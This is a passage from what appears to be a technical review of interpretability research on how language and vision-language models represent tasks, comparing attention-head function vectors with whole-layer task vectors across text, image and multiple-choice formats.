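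The EEG data add little support for a division between heads that represent a relation and heads that produce the answer. Pinier and colleagues measured how similarly each head represented eight patterns, then compared those similarities with the ones in frontal EEG recordings of people doing a version of the task with icons. The correlation between a head's resemblance to the recordings and its FV score averaged only 0.02. For concept scores the average was 0.10, and the correlation was negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model. The brain measure is coarse because eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare.

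A model can also do well on a task without a format-independent representation that RSA can detect. Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads whose representations of "next" and "previous" stayed similar between familiar lists, such as days of the week, and arbitrary sequences of words or letters. No head scored above 0.16, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for relations such as antonyms. Llama-3.1-70B still got 98 percent of the familiar lists and 62 percent of the arbitrary sequences right. The model may use separate methods for different kinds of list, or it may represent the shared idea in a way that cosine similarity does not capture.

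### Why whole-layer vectors appear more shared

Whole-layer task vectors, like those of Hendel and colleagues, can transfer even when a task moves from text to images. The six tasks in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* include naming a country's capital given the country's name or flag. The table gives average accuracy in the vision-language model Idefics2.

| Source of the task vector | Image query | Text query |
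|---|---|---|
| Five text examples | 51% | 65% |
| Five image examples | 31% | 42% |

Accuracy on image queries was 1 percent without a task vector. Text examples gave better vectors than image examples, even when the query was an image. The researchers suggest that image examples are noisier because the model must recognise what each picture shows before it can infer the task.

These results suggest much more sharing than the function vector results do, but whole-layer vectors can be interchangeable even if different heads identify the task from text and from images. Replacing the whole vector also gives later layers a complete state of a kind they normally receive, while a function vector is added to the existing state.

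Whole-layer vectors are also similar across tasks. Vectors for different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 when one came from a vision-language model and the other from the text-only model it was built on. Vectors for the same task reached 0.89 for Idefics2 and 0.95 for LLaVA-v1.5. Similarity between whole-layer vectors therefore has to be judged against a high baseline, whereas FVs from different formats have near-zero similarity.

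The choice of formats also matters. A picture of the Greek flag and the word "Greece" are very different inputs, but the answer to both is "Athens". A multiple-choice prompt changes the answer from a word to a letter, so the model has to prepare a different kind of output. Later layers may well use the same vector for text and images but need a different one for multiple choice. Applying both methods to the same model, with both kinds of change, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the formats.

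A model may not use a task vector on its own, even if the vector transfers well. Idefics2 answered 18 percent of image queries correctly when the researchers put five text examples before the query, compared with 51 percent when they patched in the vector from those examples. Without patching, the model often described the image or repeated its input instead of doing the task. It had evidently formed a usable representation of the task from the text, but often failed to apply it to the image.
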